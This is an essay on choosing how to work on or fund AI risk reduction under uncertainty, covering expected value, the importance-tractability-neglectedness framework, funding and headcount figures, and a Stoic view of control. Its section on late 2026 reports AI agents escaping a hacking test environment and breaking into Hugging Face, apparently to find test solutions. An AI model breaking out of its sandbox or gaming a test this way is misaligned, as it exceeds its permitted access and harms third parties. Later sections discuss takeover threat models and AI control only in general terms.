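# How individuals and organisations can choose what to do about AI risk under uncertainty

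## The choice to be made and what is uncertain about it

People who want to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have to commit money and years of work before they know how the technology will develop. Often they never find out what their contribution changed. Choosing well in this position is a problem of decision-making under uncertainty, and the methods for it come from probability theory, economics and a much older philosophical debate about what is within a person's power.

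A software engineer with a secure job outside AI might wonder whether to leave it for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A foundation might have $100 million to allocate. The engineer can do roughly one job at a time, while the foundation can spread its money over dozens of grants or hold some of it back.

Individuals and organisations worry about the same few dangers. Loss of control means that capable AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and nobody can stop or correct the systems. Concentration of power means that one company, government or AI system ends up with control that nobody else can check. Catastrophic misuse means that people use AI to do harm on a mass scale, for instance by designing a virus deadlier than any natural one. Benjamin Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* lists these three first. *We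 Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, also names loss of control and misuse, but adds serious economic disruption.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could hack. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators believe the agents were looking for solutions to the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*. As many as 700 agents took part. They stole no critical data, according to a Hugging Face founder's remarks in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The damage was therefore small, but a leading company had failed to contain its own agents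 while testing the hacking skills that made them hard to contain.

Progress has also sped up. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the Berkeley nonprofit based on the company's internal data and published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. People still direct that research. Fully autonomous self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without them, had not happened by late November, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. On 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a precaution in WPXI's *Anthropic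 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Expected value, marginal effect and counterfactual impact

The usual starting point for comparing uncertain options is expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With outcomes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, probabilities *p* and values *v*,

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + …

An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a million lives, and no other benefit, has an expected value of (1/10,000 × 1,000,000) + (9,999/10,000 × 0) = 100 lives. On this measure it is worth as much as saving 100 people for certain, although 9,999 times out of 10,000 it saves nobody. Some people would choose the certain 100, and the arithmetic alone gives them no reason to change their minds, because it shows only what the gamble is worth on average.

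The probabilities are also hard to estimate because there are no past arrivals of advanced AI to count, whereas an insurer can count past house fires. A figure such as 1 in 10,000 is therefore a degree of belief, and two well-informed people may give figures that differ by a factor of ten.

The main reason to work with expected values is that an option's most likely result can be a poor guide to its worth. The *Advanced series*, a set of articles from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a study of expert performance in which the most prolific tenth of contributors to a field get credit for about half of all contributions, and the least productive half for about 15%. In the most uneven fields, the series puts expected impact at roughly the value of an outsized success multiplied by its probability. If AI safety research is like that, an engineer who judged it by the typical researcher's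 output would undervalue it. But her estimate would then depend almost entirely on the probability of an outsized success, which is the number she is least able to estimate.

The marginal effect is what the next unit of money or work achieves, which can differ from the average effect of past spending. Suppose a research institute has spent $50 million and produced 100 useful results, at $500,000 each. If it has already hired the best people it can find, its next $10 million may produce only five more, at $2 million each. The foundation should base its decision on the $2 million figure. The marginal effect can also be better than the average, as when early money went on setting up laboratories that later researchers can share. Because $100 million is too large to treat as a single unit, the board has to ask what the first $10 million would do in a given field, then the second, and stop when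 the next $10 million would do more good somewhere else.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if one acts and what would have happened otherwise. Probably Good (2023), another source of careers advice, gives the example of a doctor who may save many lives directly but has a smaller counterfactual impact, because other doctors would have done some of the work without her. The engineer's counterfactual impact is likewise smaller if a comparable candidate would have taken the job she wants. If another donor would have paid for a project anyway, the counterfactual impact of the foundation's grant depends on what that donor does with the money instead, which could be something better, something worse or nothing.

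These ideas fit into one expression. The value of acting is the expected value if one acts minus the expected value if one does not:

value of acting = (change in *p*₁ × *v*₁) + (change in *p*₂ × *v*₂) + …

From here on, *influence* means these changes in probability. Even an enormously important outcome contributes nothing to this sum if the action doesn't change its probability.

### Three uncertainties that people run together

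The 1 in 10,000 in the example is the product of two guesses. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI causes an accident that kills a million people, and that a project would prevent the accident in 1% of the cases in which it would otherwise happen. The project would then save 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 lives in expectation. The first percentage is a belief about what AI will do, and the second is a belief about the project's influence. The calculation also assumes that the project never makes matters worse.

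Errors in the percentages multiply, so if each could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about 11 lives to 900. The assumption that the project lowers the risk matters even more. If there is a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount instead, the expected value falls to (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 100) = 20 lives. If that chance is 50%, the expected value is zero, however many lives are at stake.

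Uncertainty about what AI will do gets the most attention, largely through forecasts of when AI will reach some transformative level. Even the recent pace of progress is uncertain. METR's estimate that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the new pace holds, an engineer who spends two years retraining could see anywhere from 3 to 5.6 years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves much less weight than the benchmark scores, but the gap suggests how much the answer depends on what one measures.

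Specialists had not expected the acceleration either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders cannot easily check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

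How much one's own action would change the risk is a separate question, and better forecasts do little to settle it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Even if that is right, any particular person's choice may not change the risk by much. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. That is about 800 times the foundation's budget. A small sum can still matter a great deal if it pays for, say, a safety test that every large company later has to pass, but the foundation would need a reason to think its money does something like that.

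Even AI companies are unsure how much influence they have. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it has to make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Its caution may help to maintain a common standard if its rivals are just as careful, but may do little except change which company develops more advanced AI first if they are racing ahead.

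Amodei describes a way for one company to influence others. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those firms almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and he is well placed to observe it, but he is also an interested party, and nobody can observe what those firms would have done if the recruits had said nothing.

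It is also uncertain whether the change is for the better. Anthropic, where the engineer might well apply, is again the obvious example. Amodei's founding claim was that by building AI carefully and drawing competitors into a "Race to the Top" on safety, the company could make the overall risk lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi treats that concession as close to decisive against the strategy. He argues that a safety-minded company at the frontier induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

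The two men agree on most of the mechanism but disagree about whether the safety practices that competitors copy are good enough to make up for the speed they also copy. No published measurement comes close to settling that. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the share sale, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, whose own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led it. So informed people disagree about whether the same effort does good or harm, as well as how much.

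The redactions in METR's assessment raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster and so worsen the risks that worry METR. He also acknowledged that Anthropic has a commercial motive for secrecy, though his argument may still be sound. A foundation that funds more openness about AI research would have to decide how much detail is safe to publish.

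It is easy to confuse these uncertainties. Someone convinced that AI is very dangerous may conclude that working on it must be worthwhile, even though they could have almost no influence on the danger. Someone who gets a law passed or a laboratory funded may see that they had a real effect and assume it was good. Todd writes that every intervention "could easily make things worse rather than better", and that anyone confident that they are helping is wrong. This is stronger than it needs to be, since some confidence is surely reasonable for some projects, but an estimate of a project's value should include the possibility of harm from the start.

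### The order of the task

The engineer and the foundation can take the decision in the same six steps, though they will spend their time on different ones.

1. Compare problems. Loss of control, concentration of power and misuse differ in how much is at stake and in what further effort would achieve.
2. Judge influence. Within a problem, some things respond to what the chooser does and others do not.
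3. Weigh scenarios. AI may advance quickly or slowly, and an option that is excellent in one case may be useless in the other.
4. Check for harm, including harm that arrives indirectly, through the reactions of competitors or governments.
5. Allocate. For the foundation this means dividing a budget. For the engineer it means picking a job, or staying put and giving money or spare time.
6. Review. 80,000 Hours' *Starter Guide* (2022) advises people to make best guesses about promising long-term paths, identify the key uncertainties and update the guesses every one to three years. After a year in which progress at one leading company roughly doubled its pace, the shorter end of that range looks safer, and a foundation that makes grants throughout the year has reason to look more often than that.

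## Comparing problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness

The foundation with $100 million could spend it on AI risk, pandemics or malaria, but it can't investigate every possible grant before choosing. A common shortcut is to judge each problem on three criteria. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much progress more resources would lead to. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem gets now.

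Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, devised this framework to choose its causes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a quantitative version, which the nonprofit developed with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours both ultimately want to know how much good an extra dollar or an extra year of work would do. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024), then Open Philanthropy's managing director, describes the three criteria as proxies for that quantity, for use when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone.

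### The formula and an example

Each factor is a ratio:

importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources

neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three ratios cancels "share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal effect of money. The neglectedness ratio reflects the fact that an extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that gets $10 million a year but a 0.01% increase for a field that gets $10 billion.

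People estimate tractability by asking what share of a problem doubling resources would solve. 80,000 Hours used to score tractability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling resources might remove 10–100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, but only 1% where progress is slow.

Suppose solving problem A would do 1,000 units of good. It gets $200 million a year, and doubling that would solve 2% of it. Solving problem B would do 100 units of good. It gets $10 billion a year, and doubling that would solve 10% of it. The units can be anything, such as years of healthy life, as long as they are the same for both problems.

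| | Problem A | Problem B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good from solving all of it | 1,000 units | 100 units | 10 times as important |
| Share that a doubling solves | 2% | 10% | one-fifth as tractable |
| Current resources | $200 million | $10 billion | 50 times as neglected |
| Good from a doubling | 20 units | 10 units | |
| Good per extra $1 million | 0.1 units | 0.001 units | 100 times as much |

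Extra money achieves 100 times as much on A as on B (10 × 1/5 × 50), even though B is five times as tractable. The two would be equal if doubling A's funding solved only 0.02% of the problem, because $200 million would then buy 0.2 units, or 0.001 units per million dollars.

80,000 Hours does this calculation with scores that rise by two points for every factor of ten, so that users can add instead of multiplying. A leads by four points, the smallest gap at which the organisation is reasonably confident that one problem beats another. It treats a gap of three or less as closer to a tie. The method can produce gaps of 10,000 to 1, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe that real differences are so large, partly because a very high score may contain a mistake.

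### Logarithmic returns and the range of tractability

A doubling is a convenient unit because of a common assumption called logarithmic returns, on which every doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. If going from $200 million to $400 million solves 2% of A, then going from $400 million to $800 million solves another 2%, at twice the price. In symbols, if a doubling solves a share *k*, raising resources from *R*₀ to *R* solves

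*k* × log₂(*R*/*R*₀)

and an extra dollar solves about 1.44*k*/*R*. (The 1.44 is there because the early dollars in a doubling do more than the late ones. It is the same for every problem, so it drops out of comparisons.) The good that an extra dollar does is therefore inversely proportional to the money already in the field. A would keep its lead over B until its own funding reached $20 billion, if nothing changed for B.

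Returns diminish because people usually take the best opportunities first. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved a life for about $300 during the 2000s. Organisations such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, have largely taken those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes today cost around $3,000 per life saved.

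Suppose a research problem might take $1 million or $10 billion to solve, and nobody has reason to think any order of magnitude is much more likely than another. Each doubling of spending then has about the same chance of reaching the required amount. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes this argument, with some evidence from mathematics, where people prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially.

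The essay then argues that tractability varies much less than people think. Its baseline is a problem where doubling the resources would solve 10% of it. A problem ten times as tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, before one could expect to solve 10% of it. Humanity could probably do better than that even on settling Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics. So for most problems that anyone would seriously consider, a doubling would solve between 1% and 100% of the problem, a 100-fold range.

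If this is right, A's lead over B is hard to overturn. If each doubling of funding solved 0.02% of A, solving a tenth of it would take 500 doublings, and the world economy couldn't pay for 50. Anyone who puts A's tractability that low is in effect claiming that money can't solve it.

The essay makes exceptions for problems that may be physically impossible to solve, such as teleportation, and for problems that nobody has a plan for solving. It also excludes problems with a different pattern of returns. For example, clearing a heap of rubbish costs about the same per tonne from start to finish, so it hardly matters how much other people have already spent.

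Knowledge of a particular problem can also override the assumption of logarithmic returns. One reader of the essay gave the example of the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the virus emerged, but doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved little, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of success. Logarithmic returns are best understood as a starting assumption for someone who knows little about a problem's structure.

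### How neglected AI risk is

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. The funders listed by Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, gave a total of about $570 million in 2025, of which $409 million came from Coefficient Giving. They are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient accounts for $1 billion of this, the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million, Longview Philanthropy for $200 million and ten smaller funders for the rest.

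These totals are rough because they count some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and because several of the 2026 figures are estimates. According to a note in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient's figure for 2025 includes only public grants. The list also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves. But these problems probably don't account for a threefold increase in one year. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, an extra dollar in 2026 would do less than a third of the good it would have done in 2025. The foundation's $100 million would have added nearly a fifth to the 2025 total, but adds only about a twentieth to the 2026 total.

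The best headcount of people working on AI safety is a year old. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, compared with estimates of 300 and 100 in 2022. The author listed every organisation he could find and guessed its staff numbers from its website, LinkedIn and published work.

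The true number is probably higher. One reader noticed that the author's latest count had raised his earlier figures for past years, and suggested that the current figure might also need to rise by 50–100%. Another objected, in a discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, that the method counts people employed at AI safety organisations and so misses academics who do the same work under another label. The method also overcounts in places. The count includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI. A reasonable guess for the whole field is around 2,000 people.

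Todd writes that thousands of people, including those who work on pandemics, work full-time on reducing the risks, while more than 100,000 work on speeding AI up. Neglectedness counts only resources that go towards solving the problem, so the 100,000 don't belong in that factor. Their work may make the problem larger or harder to solve, but this affects importance and tractability, and dividing by their number as well would count the same harm twice.

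Companies that sell AI have commercial reasons to make it reliable, so some of their work helps reduce AI risk. 80,000 Hours recommends leaving such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and lowering the tractability score instead, because other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

The engineer and the foundation should also use different figures here. Headcount has lately grown by about 21% a year in technical work and 30% in non-technical work. If that trend held, the total would reach roughly 1,400 by autumn 2026. Funding has more than tripled. The marginal effect of another skilled worker has therefore fallen much less than that of another dollar, though some of the new money will surely be spent on hiring.

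### How much a doubling would achieve

Nobody can measure what share of AI risk another $1.85 billion would remove. It is also unclear what solving 2% of the problem would mean, because a method that almost keeps a powerful AI system under control may be worth very little. 80,000 Hours uses expected value in such cases, so a 2% chance of a complete solution counts as solving 2% of the problem.

Todd is fairly optimistic about the research. He thinks a growing number of concrete projects can help, such as building better tests for misbehaviour or using many weaker AI systems to monitor a stronger one. He also thinks engineering and operations are rapidly becoming the bottleneck. He considers work against engineered pandemics unusually tractable. Governments could sequence the genetic material in wastewater to catch a new virus early, stockpile better protective equipment, and fit buildings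 with ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air.

A reader commenting on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* cites the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, that there is no promising way to approach the core problem. If the institute is right, controlling very advanced AI falls under the essay's exception for problems without a plan, and the 100-fold range doesn't apply. Stockpiling protective equipment clearly doesn't fall under that exception, so the foundation would do better to estimate tractability separately for each part of AI risk.

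The grantmaker Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years, and importance significantly more, according to its *Strategic Cause Selection*. It reasons that a cause that looks intractable in its second year may look tractable in its fifth. It cites its early support for the American movement to allow more housebuilding, which has since won major reforms in New York and California. But the funder chose this example, and one success is little evidence of how many unpromising causes stayed that way.

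### Importance and the probability of catastrophe

The importance of AI risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and informed people disagree widely about that. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* reports that many AI alignment researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) from transformative AI at around 30%. It compares this with the philosopher Toby Ord's rough estimate of 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century. With those numbers, AI would be 300 times as important as nuclear war. But people who choose to work on AI alignment are more likely than others to think the danger is serious, so their estimate is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

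Sceptics have a serious case that AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes, is unlikely. Companies would have to build systems capable of it, those systems would have to pursue aims that conflict with ours, the safeguards would have to fail, and people would have to be unable to recover. Someone who gives each step a one-in-five chance, assuming the steps before it have happened, arrives at a 0.16% chance of takeover, while someone who gives each step a 60% chance arrives at 13%. Neither set of numbers is absurd. Sceptics can also argue that businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, which would leave time to notice and correct failures while they are still small.

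The chain describes only one route to disaster, though, and misuse or concentration of power could also lead there. Recent events don't show which view is right. The break-in at Hugging Face fits both, since OpenAI failed to contain its agents but the damage stayed small.

Importance is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so disagreement about that probability can change the ranking. Suppose A's 1,000 units assume a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the true chance is 0.1%, A is worth 10 units and ties with B. A sceptic can therefore reject AI risk as a priority without holding any view about tractability. At 1%, A still leads by 10 to 1, although tripling its funding would cut that to about 3 to 1. The foundation's board only has to decide whether the probability is above or below the point at which its choice would change, not agree on an exact figure. In this example, that is much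 easier for someone who puts the probability at 5% than for someone who puts it at 0.2%.

The importance of AI risk depends on values as well as forecasts. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, which gives great weight to future generations, so it considers extinction far worse than the deaths alone. But AI risk can be important without that view. If one counts only the 8 billion or so people alive now, a 0.1% chance of extinction still means 8 million expected deaths.

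### Survival and the quality of the future

People who care about the distant future disagree about whether survival is the only thing worth working on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues against this rule.

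The paper divides the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, with the subscript 0 for doing nothing and 1 for acting. Then

value of acting = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first product is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the world better if we survive. Maxipok covers only the first gain.

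That can lead to bad choices. In the paper's example, terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasted. If a good future is worth 100, the government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 by preventing extinction and loses 1 × 5 = 5 by making the future worse. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government, despite the net loss of 4.

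The rule would be reasonable if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless, since the value of the future would then depend almost entirely on whether we survive. The paper considers several reasons to believe this. Surviving societies might all converge on something close to the best possible future, but a permanent dictator could find out what is morally right and not care. There might be an upper limit on value that most decent futures come near, but it's hard to see why there would be a matching limit on suffering, so bad futures could still differ enormously. The best use of resources might also be so much better than any other that only near-perfect futures count for much. The paper takes no position on that, but argues that different groups may divide up the future's resources and some may use them well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere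 between the two extremes.

The objection to Maxipok is convincing, but it is much less clear that anyone can now improve the quality of the distant future, because a benefit that fades after a century matters little over such a long period. The paper argues that the coming century may settle values, institutions and the distribution of power more or less permanently, for example through a world government, the legal rights of digital beings or the division of resources in space. The case depends heavily on this claim, which is also its most speculative part.

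Neglectedness is one reason to work on the questions that would follow the arrival of human-level AI, such as how to treat digital minds and how to govern space. Todd estimates that only tens of people worldwide work on them. If the number is 50, one more person is a 2% increase, compared with 0.05% in a field of 2,000. The neglected work could therefore be almost 40 times less promising on importance and tractability combined and still be the better choice for an additional researcher. However, 80,000 Hours warns that returns may increase rather than diminish when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, so the formula is least reliable for fields this small.

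### When a direct estimate is better

One objection to the three-factor formula is that it needs information that would make it unnecessary. Using it requires knowing what share of a problem would be solved if spending on it doubled. Someone who knows that share, the cost of the doubling and the value of a solution can already work out the good done per dollar. It would be simpler to estimate that directly, without measuring the whole problem or adding up everybody else's spending. A direct estimate also works whether or not returns diminish.

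For some problems, directly estimating what another dollar would do is clearly the better method. Oehlsen compares malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, with cancer in rich countries, which killed roughly 7,420. Preventive malaria drugs cost between $5 and $6.50 per child per year. A grantmaker can use figures like these, and evidence about how well the drugs work, to make that estimate. Asking how neglected malaria is adds little.

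Few such figures exist for AI risk. 80,000 Hours says direct estimates are hardest for political advocacy, original research, and fields without well-studied interventions, and most work on AI risk fits at least one of these categories. It is often easier to estimate what doubling the field might achieve than what $1,000 would. Even so, the three factors alone aren't enough to decide how to spend $100 million. The foundation also has to look at the research itself and ask whether it is likely to work.

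Each method can also serve as a check on the other. Suppose the board is considering a $10 million grant to develop a safety test. It guesses that there is a 2% chance that the grant leads the large AI companies to adopt the test, and that adoption would lower the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. The expected reduction is 2% of 0.1 percentage points, or 0.002 points, which is 0.02% of the whole risk. The grant would add about 0.54% to this year's giving. At that rate, doubling the whole field would remove around 3.7% of the risk (0.02 ÷ 0.54), which is near the low end of the usual range for tractability, so the estimate is not absurd. If the board had guessed a 50% chance of adoption, the same calculation would imply that doubling the field removes more than 90% of the risk. The grant could be that exceptional, but it is more likely that the board's guess is too optimistic.

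### Whether neglectedness gets too much weight

Neglectedness is the easiest of the three factors to look up, which may be why people rely on it so heavily. They often dismiss a cause such as climate change simply because it already gets a lot of money. An entrepreneur wouldn't normally stay out of an industry just because others were investing heavily in it.

Neglectedness can mislead when nobody works on a problem or when the problem is defined very narrowly. If nobody works on a problem, any contribution is an infinite proportional increase. Almost any problem also looks neglected if it is described narrowly enough. Poverty gets a great deal of aid, but "the poverty of this particular person" may get none, although helping her is no more cost-effective than helping her neighbour. 80,000 Hours addresses these difficulties by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a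 thorough search shows otherwise, and by warning against comparing a narrow problem with a broad one.

A harder difficulty is that people may have had good reasons not to work on a neglected problem. Another reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and couldn't find any organisations to fund. Low spending can be a sign of low tractability, and an estimate that treats the two as independent will then be too optimistic. But neglect can also have other causes. In an example from Coefficient Giving, cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding. The prospects of the research are unlikely to explain the whole difference, and a much likelier explanation is that tuberculosis mostly kills poor people.

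Whether neglectedness is a good sign depends on why a problem gets little money. It is a good sign if the victims can't pay or vote, or if the work is unfashionable, but not if capable people have looked and found nothing worth doing.

How much weight neglectedness deserves also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, the tripling of AI safety funding cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than two-thirds. If they are closer to linear, the tripling barely changes that value. Returns in AI safety plausibly fall somewhere in between, because early researchers took some of the easy opportunities but also built tools and trained people.

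A crowded problem can also contain neglected solutions. Coefficient Giving says it will work on a crowded cause if the cause is important enough, because a donor with expertise can often find places where money would still achieve a lot. AI safety seems to be unevenly staffed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 120 people in interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, and 11 in AI control, which tries to prevent harm even if a model has bad aims. The only organisation it lists under support for whistleblowers has five staff.

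These categories are crude. The count gives each organisation a single label, so it treats all 40 of Anthropic's listed researchers as working on interpretability. Still, the engineer would learn more from numbers like these than from the total, because an extra person is a much larger addition to AI control than to AI safety as a whole. But a solution can also be neglected because it's a poor one.

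### Counting the work that AI will do

The figures so far count only the money and people available now. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour* argues that they should also include the work that AI systems will do later. For example, few philosophers today study infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value. But if future AI systems can do the philosophy, and nobody needs the answer before then, the problem is much less neglected than it looks.

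Future AI labour can greatly change an estimate of neglectedness. Suppose people will put 100 years of work into a question before anyone needs the answer, and AI systems will add the equivalent of 900 more. An extra year of human work then adds 0.1% to the total instead of 1%, so the question is ten times less neglected. If people need the answer before the AI labour arrives, the extra year still adds 1%.

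Under the proposal, four features make it unwise to leave a problem to later AI. Some work has a deadline, such as testing a model before its release. Some has to be ready by the time AI reaches a certain level of ability. For example, we may need to monitor the written reasoning of AI systems for signs of trouble in order to use human-level AI safely. AI may also be bad at a task, or people may not trust it to do the task. The article's example is macrostrategy, the study of humanity's broadest priorities, though judgements about what AI can't do tend to become outdated quickly. Finally, the future owners of AI systems may not assign them to a problem if it is obscure, taboo or against their commercial interests.

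AI labour is already accelerating work at Anthropic, and safety researchers can use similar tools. But this labour may go mainly into making AI more capable, and an AI system that people can't trust is a poor choice for investigating its own trustworthiness. It would therefore be a mistake to discount alignment research heavily on the assumption that aligned AI will finish it.

The adjustment matters most when someone is choosing between projects within AI safety. It favours the engineer who builds tests for next year's models over one who begins a ten-year theoretical programme, unless AI systems will need people to do the early theoretical work before they can continue it. It also gives the foundation a reason to prepare for buying AI labour. Todd recommends securing computing power, access to models and money that safety researchers could deploy at very short notice if progress suddenly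 accelerated. How much the foundation should hold back for this depends on when it expects such labour to become available.

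## Sorting problems by what one can control

A problem can score well on importance, tractability and neglectedness even if a particular person can do nothing useful about it. An international treaty on AI might be very valuable, but an engineer can't negotiate one. The controllability criterion is meant to account for this by having people put effort only into what they can control or influence. It comes from Stoicism, a school of philosophy that began in Greece around 300 BC and later flourished in Rome.

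### The Stoic division

In *The Handbook*, Epictetus divides everything into what is within our power (our opinions, aims, desires and aversions) and what is beyond it (our bodies, property, reputation and positions in society). Philosophers now call this the dichotomy of control.

Epictetus counts less as within our power than a modern reader might expect. The engineer can decide to apply for a safety job, but she doesn't control whether she gets it or stays healthy enough to do it. The foundation's board can approve a grant but can't make the research succeed. Epictetus promises that people who lay claim only to what is truly theirs will never be hindered or harmed. When something troubles them, he says, they should check whether it is within their power and, if it isn't, be ready to say that it is nothing to them.

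The Stoic dichotomy of control is a doctrine about how to live well, and Epictetus did not propose it as a way to divide up a budget. *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (Murray, 2017) explains that the Stoics considered only virtue good, and events outside a person's control neither good nor bad in the moral sense. Read literally, that would include human extinction. The Stoics still did not think people should ignore the suffering of others, because virtue includes justice and courage, and it is hard to be just or brave without helping anyone.

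### Applying the division to AI

The philosopher Bernardo Bolaños Guerra and the sociologist Jorge Luis Morton Gutiérrez apply the dichotomy to AI in *On singularity and the Stoics*, published in *AI and Ethics*. They explain their view at length in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#20 Bernardo Bolaños and Jorge Luis Morton*. Bolaños gives the example of conscious machines, which the philosopher David Chalmers thinks could exist within a decade. Bolaños says a philosophy professor can't control whether that happens, but we can control how we prepare, which values we hold and what governance we build.

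People can accept what they can't control and still keep it in mind. Bolaños recommends an exercise from the Roman Stoic Seneca, who advised people to imagine poverty, exile and illness in advance so that these would shock them less. Morton compares advanced AI to the German forests where the emperor Marcus Aurelius, also a Stoic, fought his wars. A wise commander can't remove the dangers of such a place, but he scouts the terrain before he marches in.

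They ask ordinary users mainly for temperance. People should stop and think before they post a photograph of their children or buy something because a discount is about to expire. But they shouldn't withdraw from technology altogether, because then they couldn't understand its risks or do anything about them.

Designers should look for harm before it happens. One of the hosts imagines a company that trains a model to sort job applications and finds that it favours Anglo-Saxon men. Morton says the company should recognise this as an injustice, however much money the model saves, and use the model only in a way that prevents the harm or reduces it as far as possible. He also wants the builders of more advanced AI to try to give it values such as compassion, in case they lose control of it.

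Policymakers have to deal with bias, privacy and unexplained decisions in today's AI and prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bolaños thinks society should invest as much in aligning AI with human values as in building new AI.

The two men disagree about how likely superintelligence is. Bolaños gives weight to the personal probability estimates of experts such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, while Morton leans towards the view that today's language models only predict the next word. Morton still argues that even a 3% chance would justify preparing. That is sensible, but it is an expected-value argument rather than a Stoic one, because it depends on how high the stakes are and not on what anyone can control.

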